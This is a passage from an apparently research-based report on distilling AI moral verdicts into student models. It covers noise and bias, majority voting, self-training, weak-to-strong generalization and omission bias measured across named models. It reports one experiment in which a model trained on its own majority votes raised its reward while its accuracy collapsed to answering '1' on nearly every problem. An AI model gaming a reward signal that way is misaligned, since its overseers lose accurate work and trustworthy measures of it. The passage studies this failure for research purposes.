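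This can happen when the right answer depends on a combination of cues. A judge may count a lie against the narrator, except when the lie protected a surprise party. A weighted sum gives lying the same weight in every story, so it drops the exception along with the judge's lapses of attention. It can also happen when the judge notices a cue the researchers left off their list. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave judges the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves.

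In some of the 35 studies Kaufmann and Wittmann list, the model did clearly worse than the judge it imitated. When clinicians estimated patients' IQ from summaries of inkblot tests, replacing them with their models lowered the correlation by 0.14 in one comparison and 0.17 in another. The correlation fell by 0.19 for students doing the same task and by 0.06 for polygraph examiners. It rose by 0.07 for physicians judging the risk of coronary disease and by 0.17 for psychology students predicting other students' grades. When a model does worse than its judge, the lens model equation implies a positive C unless the model's predictions correlate negatively with the outcome, so at least some of these judges' apparent inconsistency was probably knowledge.

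Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the success of bootstrapping depended on the field or on the judge's expertise. But bootstrapping did work better when accuracy was measured against objective outcomes, such as bankruptcies, than against test scores or other people's judgments. Reference verdicts on moral cases are usually other people's judgments, so developers may not see the same gains there.

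### Random weights

Dawes explained bootstrapping in 1971 much as Goldberg did. Headaches and boredom make a decision maker apply valid principles poorly, and the model extracts the principles without these lapses. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong". He had begun to wonder whether the judge's weights mattered at all, and asked an assistant to replace them with random ones. The assistant fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The assistant then drew the sizes at random 10,000 times for each task.

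| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights (average) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

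The random models beat the judges on four of the five tasks and tied on the fifth. They also beat the models of the judges on three tasks, and equal weights beat both on all five. Dawes's explanation is that accuracy depends only weakly on the exact weights. Even the judge who doubles the wrong two of four weights has a G of 0.8. Any weighted sum with the right signs will therefore do reasonably well, and a judge's model may succeed because it is a weighted sum, not because it has captured anything special about the judge. Dawes said only "may" because he was reluctant to give up the idea that a model can "distill the essence" of expertise.

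Goldberg's averaged judge is some evidence that weighted sums are not simply better than people. If they were, a model of the averaged judge should have beaten that judge, and it did not. Applying a policy consistently probably helps, and so does a simple form that happens to suit the task. A language model trained on another's verdicts might therefore improve on them partly because of its own tendencies in learning across cases, and not only because it removes noise.

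### Averaging many forecasters

Regression removes noise indirectly, by fitting a policy. Averaging several judges' answers removes it more directly. Two studies of forecasters measured how much of the benefit comes from reducing noise.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a statistical model that divides forecasting error into the three components named in the paper's title. It illustrates them with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right forecast is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. This variation is information because it tracks the outcome. A forecaster who mistakenly relies on an unrelated coin will also alternate between 0.5 and 0, but this variation is noise. A forecaster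 who believes the coin favours heads will give probabilities that are too high on average, which is bias.

They applied the model to forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of participants estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers tried three ways to improve the forecasts, all of which reduced noise: training in probabilistic reasoning, work in teams, and special teams for the top 2 percent of forecasters.

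The training is the most instructive for anyone who wants to correct a model's biases. It was designed to remove bias by warning people about overconfidence, neglect of base rates and other biases. Among people working alone, it improved accuracy mainly by making forecasts less erratic. The reduction in noise lowered the average squared error of their probabilities by 6.2 percent, and the reduction in bias lowered it by only 0.8 percent. Removing all the noise would have cut the error by about half, and removing all the bias by roughly a quarter. These figures depend on the statistical model, and the researchers acknowledge that its noise term could include systematic effects they didn't model.

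A second study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), examined the effects of combining forecasts. Averaging the probabilities given by untrained people reduced noise, which improved the error score by 0.07. It also increased bias and lost information, which together worsened the score by 0.02, for a net improvement of about 0.05. The bias arises because probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, so noise mostly pushes forecasts near 1 down and forecasts near 0 up, and the average ends up too close to 0.5.

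To avoid the ordinary average's bias toward 0.5, they converted the probabilities to an unlimited scale, averaged them there and converted the result back. The improvement then came entirely from noise reduction, and the average had the same bias and information as the typical forecaster. They conclude that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people brought only a small further improvement and did not reduce the ordinary average's bias.

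Averaging treats every disagreement as noise, so it can dilute the forecast of the one person who has read the decisive piece of news. A more complex method, which allowed for forecasters knowing different things, reduced bias and noise and made better use of information. It reduced bias by pushing the combined forecast away from 0.5, which helped because the individual forecasts in these tournaments happened to be too close to 0.5. The same push would have increased bias if the forecasts had already been too extreme.

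In these studies, noise means any variation between forecasters that is unrelated to the outcome. If one person always overestimates the risk of a coup and the others do not, that person's error still counts as noise, and averaging over the group dilutes it. Asking the same person again would not reduce it.

### Copying a distribution and sharpening it

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained on experts' answers can outperform the best of the experts. The usual training objective rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in its data. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the model's probabilities become the average of the experts'. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best score in the group. With only one expert, the student's probabilities are the same as the expert's,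 so a student that perfectly copies its generator's 70 to 30 split on the tea story is right exactly as often as the generator.

The gain comes from sampling the student's answers at a lower temperature. For a one-word verdict, this in effect raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a split of 70 to 30 becomes about 84 to 16. As the temperature approaches zero, the split approaches 100 to 0, so sampling at a low temperature is in effect taking a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that a student can beat the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the student's most probable answer would beat that expert.

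They also proved that the student can outperform a single noisy expert, one who sometimes picks an answer at random and otherwise gives the right one. Such an expert's most common answer is always right, so the expert has no stable errors. The generator from the previous section does have them, because its most common verdict is wrong on 30 of the 100 cases. On those 30, lowering the student's temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of a right answer from 30 percent to about 16 percent. If the provider allows it, a developer can also lower the generator's temperature and get much the same effect without training a student.

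To test the theory, the researchers trained small language models on written records of online chess games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from large improvements in relatively few positions. This would make sense if weaker players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

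### A hundred experts and one generator

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, showed how much a student can gain if its teachers make different mistakes. They invented facts connecting fictional people, places and other entities. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew 20 percent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and the experts' errors were independent of one another. After training on texts from 100 such experts, a small language model (GPT-2) correctly answered over 80 percent of questions about the facts at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent, as Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts.

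The jump from 20 to over 80 percent is possible because the experts make different mistakes. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. The right answer is then usually the most common, even though most experts are wrong.

When the only possible moral verdicts are "at fault" and "not at fault", experts who are wrong can't split their votes among different wrong answers. If 80 of 100 experts are wrong, all 80 give the same verdict, and the majority vote is wrong. Independent errors are also hard to find outside a simulation. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote does not always cancel them.

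A simulated expert who was wrong about a fact gave the same wrong answer every time. These stable errors became noise only because the other 99 experts made different ones. A student trained on only one expert's texts, however many, would have learned that expert's mistakes along with the 20 percent of facts the expert had right.

Repeated samples from one generator come from the same trained network, so they share whatever it learned wrongly. Each sample is drawn afresh, but on any one case every sample has the same chance of being right. On the 100 cases, a single verdict is right 65 percent of the time on average. If nine independent experts each had a 65 percent chance of being right on every case, their majority would be right 83 percent of the time, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. The majority of nine samples from the generator is right only 72 percent of the time,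 because its errors are concentrated in the same 30 cases, where further samples mostly repeat the wrong verdict.

Using several generators would help to the extent that they get different cases wrong. If they have all learned the same omission bias, a vote between them will preserve it.

### What more votes can do

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues put this limit into a formula. The study concerns models that train on their own majority votes when no answer key is available. It applies the same split as Domingos's formula for two possible verdicts, but to the vote instead of the single answer:

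error of the vote = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is again 1 if the model's modal verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is now the chance that a majority vote among m samples differs from the modal verdict. If p is the chance that one sample is right, then V is at most e^(−2m(p − ½)²). This bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, but B does not depend on m. If the model's verdicts are not evenly split on any case, the error of the vote therefore approaches the share of cases on which the modal verdict is wrong.

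The further p is from one half, the fewer votes a majority needs to reliably match the generator's modal verdict. When the generator is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of nine votes matches that verdict 98 percent of the time. When the split is 51 to 49, a majority of 51 votes matches it only about 56 percent of the time.

For the 100 cases, the generator has a p of 0.8 on 70 cases and 0.3 on the other 30. Majority voting gives these results:

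| Votes per case | Right on the 70 cases | Right on the 30 cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 70.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5.0% | 71.2% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 1.7% | 70.5% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rises quickly, peaks at nine votes and then falls towards 70 percent. After nine votes, accuracy on the 70 cases can barely improve. On the other 30, the generator's verdicts are more evenly split, so the majority takes more votes to settle, and accuracy keeps falling as majorities that are right by chance become rarer. The peak depends on these particular numbers. If the generator had been right only 20 percent of the time on the 30 cases, the two groups would have settled at the same rate and accuracy would have risen steadily towards 70 percent.

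The best score, 71.6 percent, is higher than the 70 percent from complete averaging, although no modal verdict has changed. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. On these cases, accuracy peaks at about 71 percent when the temperature is between 0.3 and 0.4, and falls to 70 percent at zero. A student could therefore score slightly above the generator's long-run majority vote just because it has averaged a little less completely.

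Wang and colleagues also observed both parts of the error in training. They had models answer each mathematics problem 32 times and trained them to prefer the majority answer. The standard form of this method raised the accuracy of a model specialised in mathematics from 46.8 to 53.7 percent on one set of competition problems. A weaker model started at 0.8 percent accuracy on a harder set, and nearly all its majority answers were wrong. During training, the share of its answers that agreed with the majority rose to almost 100 percent, while its accuracy fell to zero.

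The researchers conclude that, without outside information, it is generally impossible to identify the cases where the majority is wrong. But in the more successful runs, the trained models occasionally solved problems that their original majority vote had gotten wrong. Voting on one problem at a time cannot explain this. The researchers suggest that the models may have transferred something they learned from related problems.

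## When does training on a generator's verdicts remove stable errors too?

The models that Wang and colleagues trained on their own majority votes occasionally solved problems that the original vote had got wrong. A simple argument suggests that this shouldn't happen. Applied to moral verdicts, it has three premises:

1. On some cases, the generator's modal verdict is wrong.
2. The student learns how to judge a case only from the generator's verdicts on that same case.
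3. The student has no knowledge of its own that bears on the case.

If all three hold, the student's most common verdict is wrong wherever the generator's is, and training can remove only sampling noise. The averaging student in the earlier tables fits this description exactly.

The first premise is true of any generator with stable errors. The other two describe a student that works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each case and nothing in it before training. In a language model, by contrast, every training case adjusts the same internal numbers, so training on a verdict about one wedding story also changes the model's answers about others. The model has usually learned from a vast amount of text before it is trained on the generator's verdicts. And when an evaluator tests it on new cases, it has no stored verdict to copy.

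Suppose the training data contain the wrong verdict on the wedding guest who left to feed a cat, along with hundreds of correct verdicts on guests who left early for comparable reasons. A student that learns a general way of judging early departures will probably clear that guest too.

### How other cases outvote a wrong label

Wilson and colleagues measured this effect on mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times (here 16) and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. One version rewarded attempts whose answer matched the answer key, and the other rewarded attempts whose answer matched the most common of the 16, right or wrong. For both versions, they calculated the update, the change that a whole batch of problems makes to the model's internal numbers.

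In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest. The first training batch for the researchers' main model, Qwen3-4B, included 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. The researchers estimate that the update based on majority votes still made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them. The other problems helped almost exactly as much as they would have if they had been labeled from the answer key.

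### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wrong labels can do two kinds of damage to an update, and the researchers separate them like this:

update from majority votes = (1 − β) × update from the answer key + E

The shrinkage, β, is how much of the correct update is missing, so the model moves in the right direction but not as far. The misdirection, E, moves the model at right angles to the correct update.

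If random mistakes flip each label with the same probability ε, and ε is below one half, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original length. With 30 percent of labels flipped, 40 percent of the length remains.

For majority votes, the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update, R, depends on how much the errors have in common:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

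- ε is now the share of problems with a wrong label, and B is the number of problems in the batch.
- s_e is the typical size of the misdirection from one wrong label, and s_g is the typical size of the correct update from one problem.
- ρ_e is the average alignment between the errors on different problems, and ρ_g is the same for the correct updates. A value of 0 means that they share no direction.

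If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. Unrelated pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, while pushes that share a direction eventually grow in proportion to it. If ρ_e is above zero, the errors accumulate as fast as the correct updates do, and R approaches a floor that no batch size removes:

R → ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

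Suppose 30 percent of labels are wrong, s_e and s_g are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.32 for a batch of 100 and 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors are as aligned as the correct updates, R is 0.40 for the small batch and 0.30 for the large one. Without shrinkage, the large batch's update would point about 17 degrees away from the correct direction with aligned errors, compared with about 2 degrees with unrelated errors.

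The researchers compared real updates by their cosine, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Two updates from the answer key had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they came from different sets of problems, because much of any update is specific to its problems. Updates from majority votes matched those from the answer key about as closely, at 0.36 to 0.83. After a correction for this sampling effect, the estimated cosine between majority-vote and answer-key updates was between 1.00 and 1.01 for all five models, which came from the Qwen and Llama families. The intervals for the two Llama models were wide, from about 0.92 to 1.07. In Qwen3-4B, the errors in the majority votes had no more in common with each other than the errors of a randomly assigned reward.

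A comparison of random label flips with flips that follow a common rule based on solution length shows that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Labels flipped | At random | By the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The clearest comparison is at 20 percent, where the confidence intervals run from 0.97 to 1.06 for random flips and from 0.25 to 0.32 for the common rule. The figure for random flips at 30 percent was too noisy for a confidence interval. At that level, the common rule moved the model slightly away from the right answers.

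Other shared tendencies did far less damage. When a separate model scored the solutions, its errors were at least as aligned as the length rule's, yet the cosine was 0.98. The formula allows this because the floor also depends on how large the errors are. So a developer who finds a shared bias in a set of verdicts can't tell from that alone how strongly it will affect the student.

### Repairs on problems outside the training data

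An update in the right direction may not remove a stable error, so the researchers also checked whether training corrected any. They took the 134 hardest problems in a standard test and sampled 64 answers to each. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on majority votes for other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20 percent).

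Some close votes change by chance. When the researchers split the trained model's samples into two halves, about 7 percent of the wrong majorities in one half were right in the other. Training corrected wrong majorities nearly three times as often, although the numbers are small and the interval for the correction rate runs from 11 to 29 percent. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong after training. Almost none of the test problems were in the training data, so the corrections must have come from what the model learned on other problems.

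Even so, training on votes mostly made the model more consistent. Across all 500 test problems, it raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 percentage points, about 90 percent of the gain from training with the answer key. It raised the accuracy of the majority answer by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from the answer key. A student can thus get most of the available improvement in single-answer accuracy while keeping most of its correctable stable errors.

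In this experiment, the researchers recomputed the labels at every step from the model's own current votes, whereas in ordinary distillation the generator's stored verdicts stay fixed. They also tried fixed labels, using the original model's majority answers to relabel the trained model's solutions. These were nearly as accurate as the current votes (right on 33 percent of problems instead of 35), but they produced only 63 percent of the correct update, compared with 98 percent with the current votes. The update was also about 25 degrees from the correct direction instead of 14.

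Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained only one model, for 26 steps with two runs per reward type, and that Qwen models are known to improve even when rewards have nothing to do with correctness. Over the nine steps they tracked, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect self-generated labels to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, or where a model returns to the same problems until its errors build up.

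### How one wrong answer can spread

A longer experiment ended in this kind of failure. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own majority votes over several passes through 7,500 mathematics problems. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end, it answered "1" to almost every problem, which was correct about 2.4 percent of the time.

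The researchers attribute the collapse to the same shared weights that make repairs possible. When "1" wins the vote on one problem, training makes "1" slightly more likely on every problem, so it wins more votes and becomes more likely still. Once all the attempts at a problem give the same answer, they all earn the same reward, so training no longer favors one over another and the model stays collapsed.

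This is compatible with the repairs because the two experiments ran under different conditions. The earlier experiment's 26 steps covered fewer than 7,000 of 29,000 available problems, so the model had little opportunity to learn to repeat isolated errors. Ye and colleagues trained on the same problems repeatedly and used a learning rate three times as high. A stronger starting model only delayed the damage. Over ten passes, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B rose from 76.3 to 79.8 percent and then fell to 75.1 percent.

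Excluding the final answer from the update prevented the collapse, because the reward could then change only the reasoning before it. With this and a more refined way of counting votes, Qwen3-1.7B reached 67.3 percent on a standard test, close to the 68.3 percent it reached with the answer key. The loop can therefore be broken without outside labels, at least in mathematics, where better reasoning tends to lead to the right answer.

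This loop can't occur when a student learns from a fixed generator, because the generator's verdicts don't change in response to the student's. The risk arises when a developer uses each student as the generator for the next one. If the first model clears most narrators of blame, repeated rounds could in principle produce a model that clears all of them.

### Copying a biased generator

A fixed generator can still pass on its bias directly. Suppose a generator rates blame on a scale from 0 to 10 and understates every rating by a fifth, giving 8 where the right rating is 10. A student that learns to match these ratings will also give 8, and more data will only help it reproduce the understatement more precisely.

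In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) studied a class of regression problems in which the teacher smooths its predictions too much. They proved that if the student simply matches the teacher, its error stays above a fixed level, regardless of the sample size or how the student is tuned.

Their remedy keeps the biased teacher but gives it a different job. Instead of predicting the answers, the teacher predicts the student's errors. If y stands for the right answers on a set of labelled cases, f for the student's current answers and T for whatever the teacher makes of the data it receives, the two methods are, in simplified form:

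- direct matching: f = T(y)
- learning from errors: new f = f − T(f − y)

In the blame example, T multiplies everything by 0.8. A student that starts at 8 is 2 points below the correct rating of 10. The teacher estimates this shortfall at 1.6, which raises the student's rating to 9.6. The remaining shortfall is 0.4, which the teacher estimates at 0.32, so the next rating is 9.92. The teacher's bias stays the same, but it applies to an error that shrinks each time. In the regression problems where this method has been studied, it approaches the right answers as the number of labelled cases grows, and no method using the same data could do so at a faster rate.

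The correction depends on y, so someone has to supply right answers for at least some cases. The generator's own ratings don't show that an 8 should have been a 10. Here the teacher also learned from labelled cases, but training a student only to match the teacher's predictions never compares the student's predictions with the labels.

Direct matching sometimes works better in practice. In tests on photographs from ten categories, the teachers were small neural networks and the students classified distorted images. Students that matched the teacher did slightly better when the distortion was mild, but learning from errors worked better when it was severe, particularly with the more biased teacher.

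### What the student already knows

The student may also correct a stable error because it already had better knowledge before training began. Researchers study this as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student learns from a weaker teacher's labels and outperforms the teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the idea to an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which GPT-4 learned from the much smaller GPT-2's labels and surpassed it in some settings.

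Their mathematical analysis shows that this can happen for different reasons. If the teacher has fitted the random noise in its own training data too closely, a student of the same kind can do better by smoothing its predictions more. This is noise reduction, and such a student can never beat a teacher that already smooths enough or too much.

Prior knowledge removes that limit in their model, where a student whose earlier training gave it features suited to the task can outperform even a teacher with the best possible amount of smoothing. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between what the student has already learned and the right answer. In another version, the task has an easy part, which is all the teacher can learn, and a hard part, which the student already knows from earlier training. The student can learn the easy part from the teacher and retain the hard part, although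 it may forget the hard part if it trains too much on the teacher's labels.

This head start can be large in language models. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher on five multiple-choice tests, where it averaged 52.6 percent. The largest student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4 percent before any training and 86.0 percent after training on the teacher's labels. Because the student started well ahead of its teacher, its final lead is no evidence that training corrected anything.

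The gain of 6.6 points is harder to interpret. The small teacher gained the same 6.6 points when the researchers trained it on its own labels, even though it had no superior knowledge to draw on. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from greater consistency or from adapting to the test format.

Outside labels helped here as well. The researchers used another test with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether a label was correct. They used this network as a filter and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. The largest student reached 87.1 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for training on true labels. Filtering also let them use each student as the next teacher and keep improving the results. But the filter was less reliable on other kinds of tasks, so one trained on factual questions might be of little use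 for moral verdicts.

A student can also drop an error because it is unable to learn it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that students in a simple class inherit only the errors they can represent. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the teachers' error. The regressions fitted to Goldberg's psychologists benefited from a similar limitation, since a weighted sum cannot reproduce the errors a psychologist makes only on a bad day.

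Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot in general show which teachers a student should learn from. Disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ but not what error they have in common. Comparing several generators may therefore expose one model's unusual leniency but miss an omission bias that all of them share. In their analysis, clean labels supply the missing information, and a few can be enough.

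### From mathematics to moral verdicts

These experiments concern mathematics, regression, images and factual questions. Applying their results to moral verdicts is an inference, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

Training is most likely to remove stable errors that are specific to one case. If the generator blames a guest for feeding the cat, but none of its other verdicts support that judgment, the student is unlikely to extend it to new cases. This assumes that the training data contain enough comparable cases with correct verdicts, and that the student learns from them instead of memorising each story. But the same process can also remove correct exceptions. Thousands of verdicts against lying could lead the student to condemn a lie that protects a surprise party, even if the generator correctly allowed it.

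A tendency such as favouring inaction should survive training. The wrong verdicts it causes, whether about an injured deer or a parent's operation, all push the student in the same direction, so adding more cases adds to the effect. In the formula, ρ_e is above zero. The student will probably also learn the tendency easily, since a large language model can readily distinguish acting from standing by.

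Stable errors may also be harder to remove from moral verdicts than from mathematical answers, because there are so few possible verdicts. Wrong answers to different equations are usually unrelated, but when the only options are "at fault" and "not at fault", every wrong verdict makes the student a little harsher or more lenient in general. These effects can cancel if the generator errs equally often in both directions, but not if it nearly always errs in the narrator's favour.

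The student's prior knowledge helps only where it is better than the generator's. That advantage is doubtful for omission bias, because Lee and colleagues found signs of the bias in existing models, and a new student may well start with some of it.

Many errors will fall somewhere between the cat and omission bias. Suppose a generator is too lenient towards narrators who mention an illness, and only 50 of 10,000 training cases mention one. A student that recognises illness as a shared feature of those 50 cases can learn the leniency and apply it to every new case that mentions an illness, even though the errors are rare enough that they might look like scattered mistakes. Whether an error is isolated therefore depends partly on which cases the student treats as alike.

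To remove a bias that survives, a developer would probably need reference verdicts on cases where it shows. For omission bias, these cases could be pairs of dilemmas that differ only in whether someone acts or stands by. The student could then learn from its errors on them. In the deer case, the developer would first have to decide whether the friend should end the deer's suffering.

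## Can bias be measured when there is no agreed right answer?

A developer can measure the noise in a generator's verdicts on the injured deer without deciding whether the friend should kill it. Similarly, Kahneman and colleagues describe targets seen from the back, where the scatter of the shots is visible but the bullseye is not. Bias is harder to measure because it is the distance from the right answer, and thoughtful people disagree about whether the friend should kill the deer.

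An evaluator needs a standard to measure bias. The available standards support different claims, and some of them don't require knowing the right verdict.

### What can serve as a standard

Most researchers compare a model's moral judgments with other people's verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference such as the answers of crowd workers or experts, 28 tested consistency, and only 10 checked whether verdicts fell within a reasonable range.

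A comparison with people's verdicts can show that a model blames narrators less often than the forum's readers do. To conclude that the model is too lenient, an evaluator also has to assume that the readers are right. If the readers share a bias with the generator, the comparison won't reveal it, and a student that corrects the bias will score lower. Omission bias could be one such bias, since psychologists first documented it in people.

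Combining several people's verdicts creates a further problem. Suppose three readers agree that a narrator is at fault if she broke a promise and had no good excuse. Ann thinks both are true and blames her. Ben thinks she broke a promise but had a good excuse. Cara thinks she had no good excuse but never made a promise. Two of the three believe she broke a promise and two believe she had no good excuse, yet two clear her. A developer who takes the majority verdict gets "not at fault", while one who takes the majority view on each condition gets "at fault". Snoswell and colleagues object to crowd-based ground truth partly because different ways of aggregating judgments give different results, with no way to choose among them.

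An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by using cases on which nearly everyone agrees. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) includes cases where all the people affected favour the same option and the relevant authority permits it, so choosing otherwise is an error on almost any moral view. If c is the share of trials in which a model picks that option, its score is 2c − 1, which is 1 for always picking it, 0 for guessing and −1 for never picking it. But a generator could answer every such case correctly and still be strongly biased where people's interests conflict, because a slight tendency is unlikely to change the verdict on an easy case.

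The remaining option is to compare a model's answers with each other. If two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong, whatever the truth about the deer, though the test doesn't show which one.

### The deer in two frames

The paired dilemmas that Lee and colleagues built work this way. In the deer case, the friend waits for instructions in the first version and acts unless stopped in the second, so four pairs of answers are possible:

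| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What happens to the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies in both versions |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both versions |
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies in the second |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first version, suffers in the second |

The answers in the top two rows reflect a stable preference about the deer. Answering "no" twice favours doing nothing whatever the consequences, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. They count answering "yes" twice as action bias.

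The main test covered eight models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. Their rates of double "no" ranged from 6 percent for Gemini to 55 percent for Gemma. Five additional models had rates between 6 and 25 percent.

Some of these pairs would appear even if no model had a bias. A model that answered at random, with even odds, would answer "no" twice on 25 percent of dilemmas. Now suppose a model's answers favor the deer's death but flip by chance 30 percent of the time. It would answer "no" to the first version with probability 0.3 and to the second with probability 0.7, so it would answer "no" to both 21 percent of the time.

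The same noise produces just as many double "yes" answers, which suggests a correction. Let a be the probability of "yes" in the first version and o the probability of "yes" in the second. Then

rate of double "no" − rate of double "yes" = 1 − a − o

For a model that has a view about the deer and departs from it equally often in both versions, a and o add up to 1 and the difference is zero. It is also zero for the coin-tosser, at 25 − 25. Applied to some of the published rates, the subtraction gives:

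| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 42.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

Noise of this kind can't explain the results for Gemma or GPT-4o-mini. Grok answered "no" twice on about one dilemma in eight, but it has no overall lean towards inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" twice least often in the main test and leans clearly towards action.

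The correction matters when a developer compares a student with its generator. Suppose a generator has a consistent preference on 80 of 100 dilemmas, and its more likely answer is "no" to both versions of the other 20. It gives its more likely answer to any version 70 percent of the time. It will then answer "no" to both versions of about 27 percent of the dilemmas and "yes" to both versions of about 19 percent, a difference of 8 points. An averaging student always gives the generator's more likely answer, so it answers "no" to both versions of the 20 biased dilemmas and never answers "yes" to both. The rate of double "no" falls from 27 to 20 percent, which makes it look as if training reduced the bias. But the difference rises from 8 to 20 points because the student shows the bias every time, even though no modal verdict has changed.

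A difference of zero can hide inconsistent answers and biases that cancel out across dilemmas. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step cut the average rate of double "no" from 30 to 14 percent but raised double "yes" from 6 to 14 percent. The overall lean disappeared, but more than a quarter of the pairs were still inconsistent. This inconsistency could be noise, or the models could favour inaction on some dilemmas and action on others. Resampling each pair would distinguish between these explanations. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine the reversed situation before giving a final answer, raised the rate of double "no" to 57 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that this prompt backfired because it first asked for a tentative answer, which the models then rationalised.

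The test also depends on the moral premise that the difference between doing harm and allowing it doesn't matter in a given pair. Someone might refuse to order a killing and also refuse to overrule a friend who has decided to carry one out. Lee and colleagues took some care over this, for example by never making the other person the agent's superior, because a model might then answer "no" out of deference. But many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they may find the two refusals consistent. The premise is weaker than a verdict on the deer, but an evaluator still has to defend it.

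### A preference for the word "no"

In both versions of every dilemma, answering "no" means not acting. A model that favoured the word "no" would therefore look the same as one that favoured inaction.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, developed a way to separate a model's view from the pull of the answer format. It starts with two opposite questions, such as "Do you approve of killing the deer?" and "Do you oppose killing the deer?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the killing when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses support. Then

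z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

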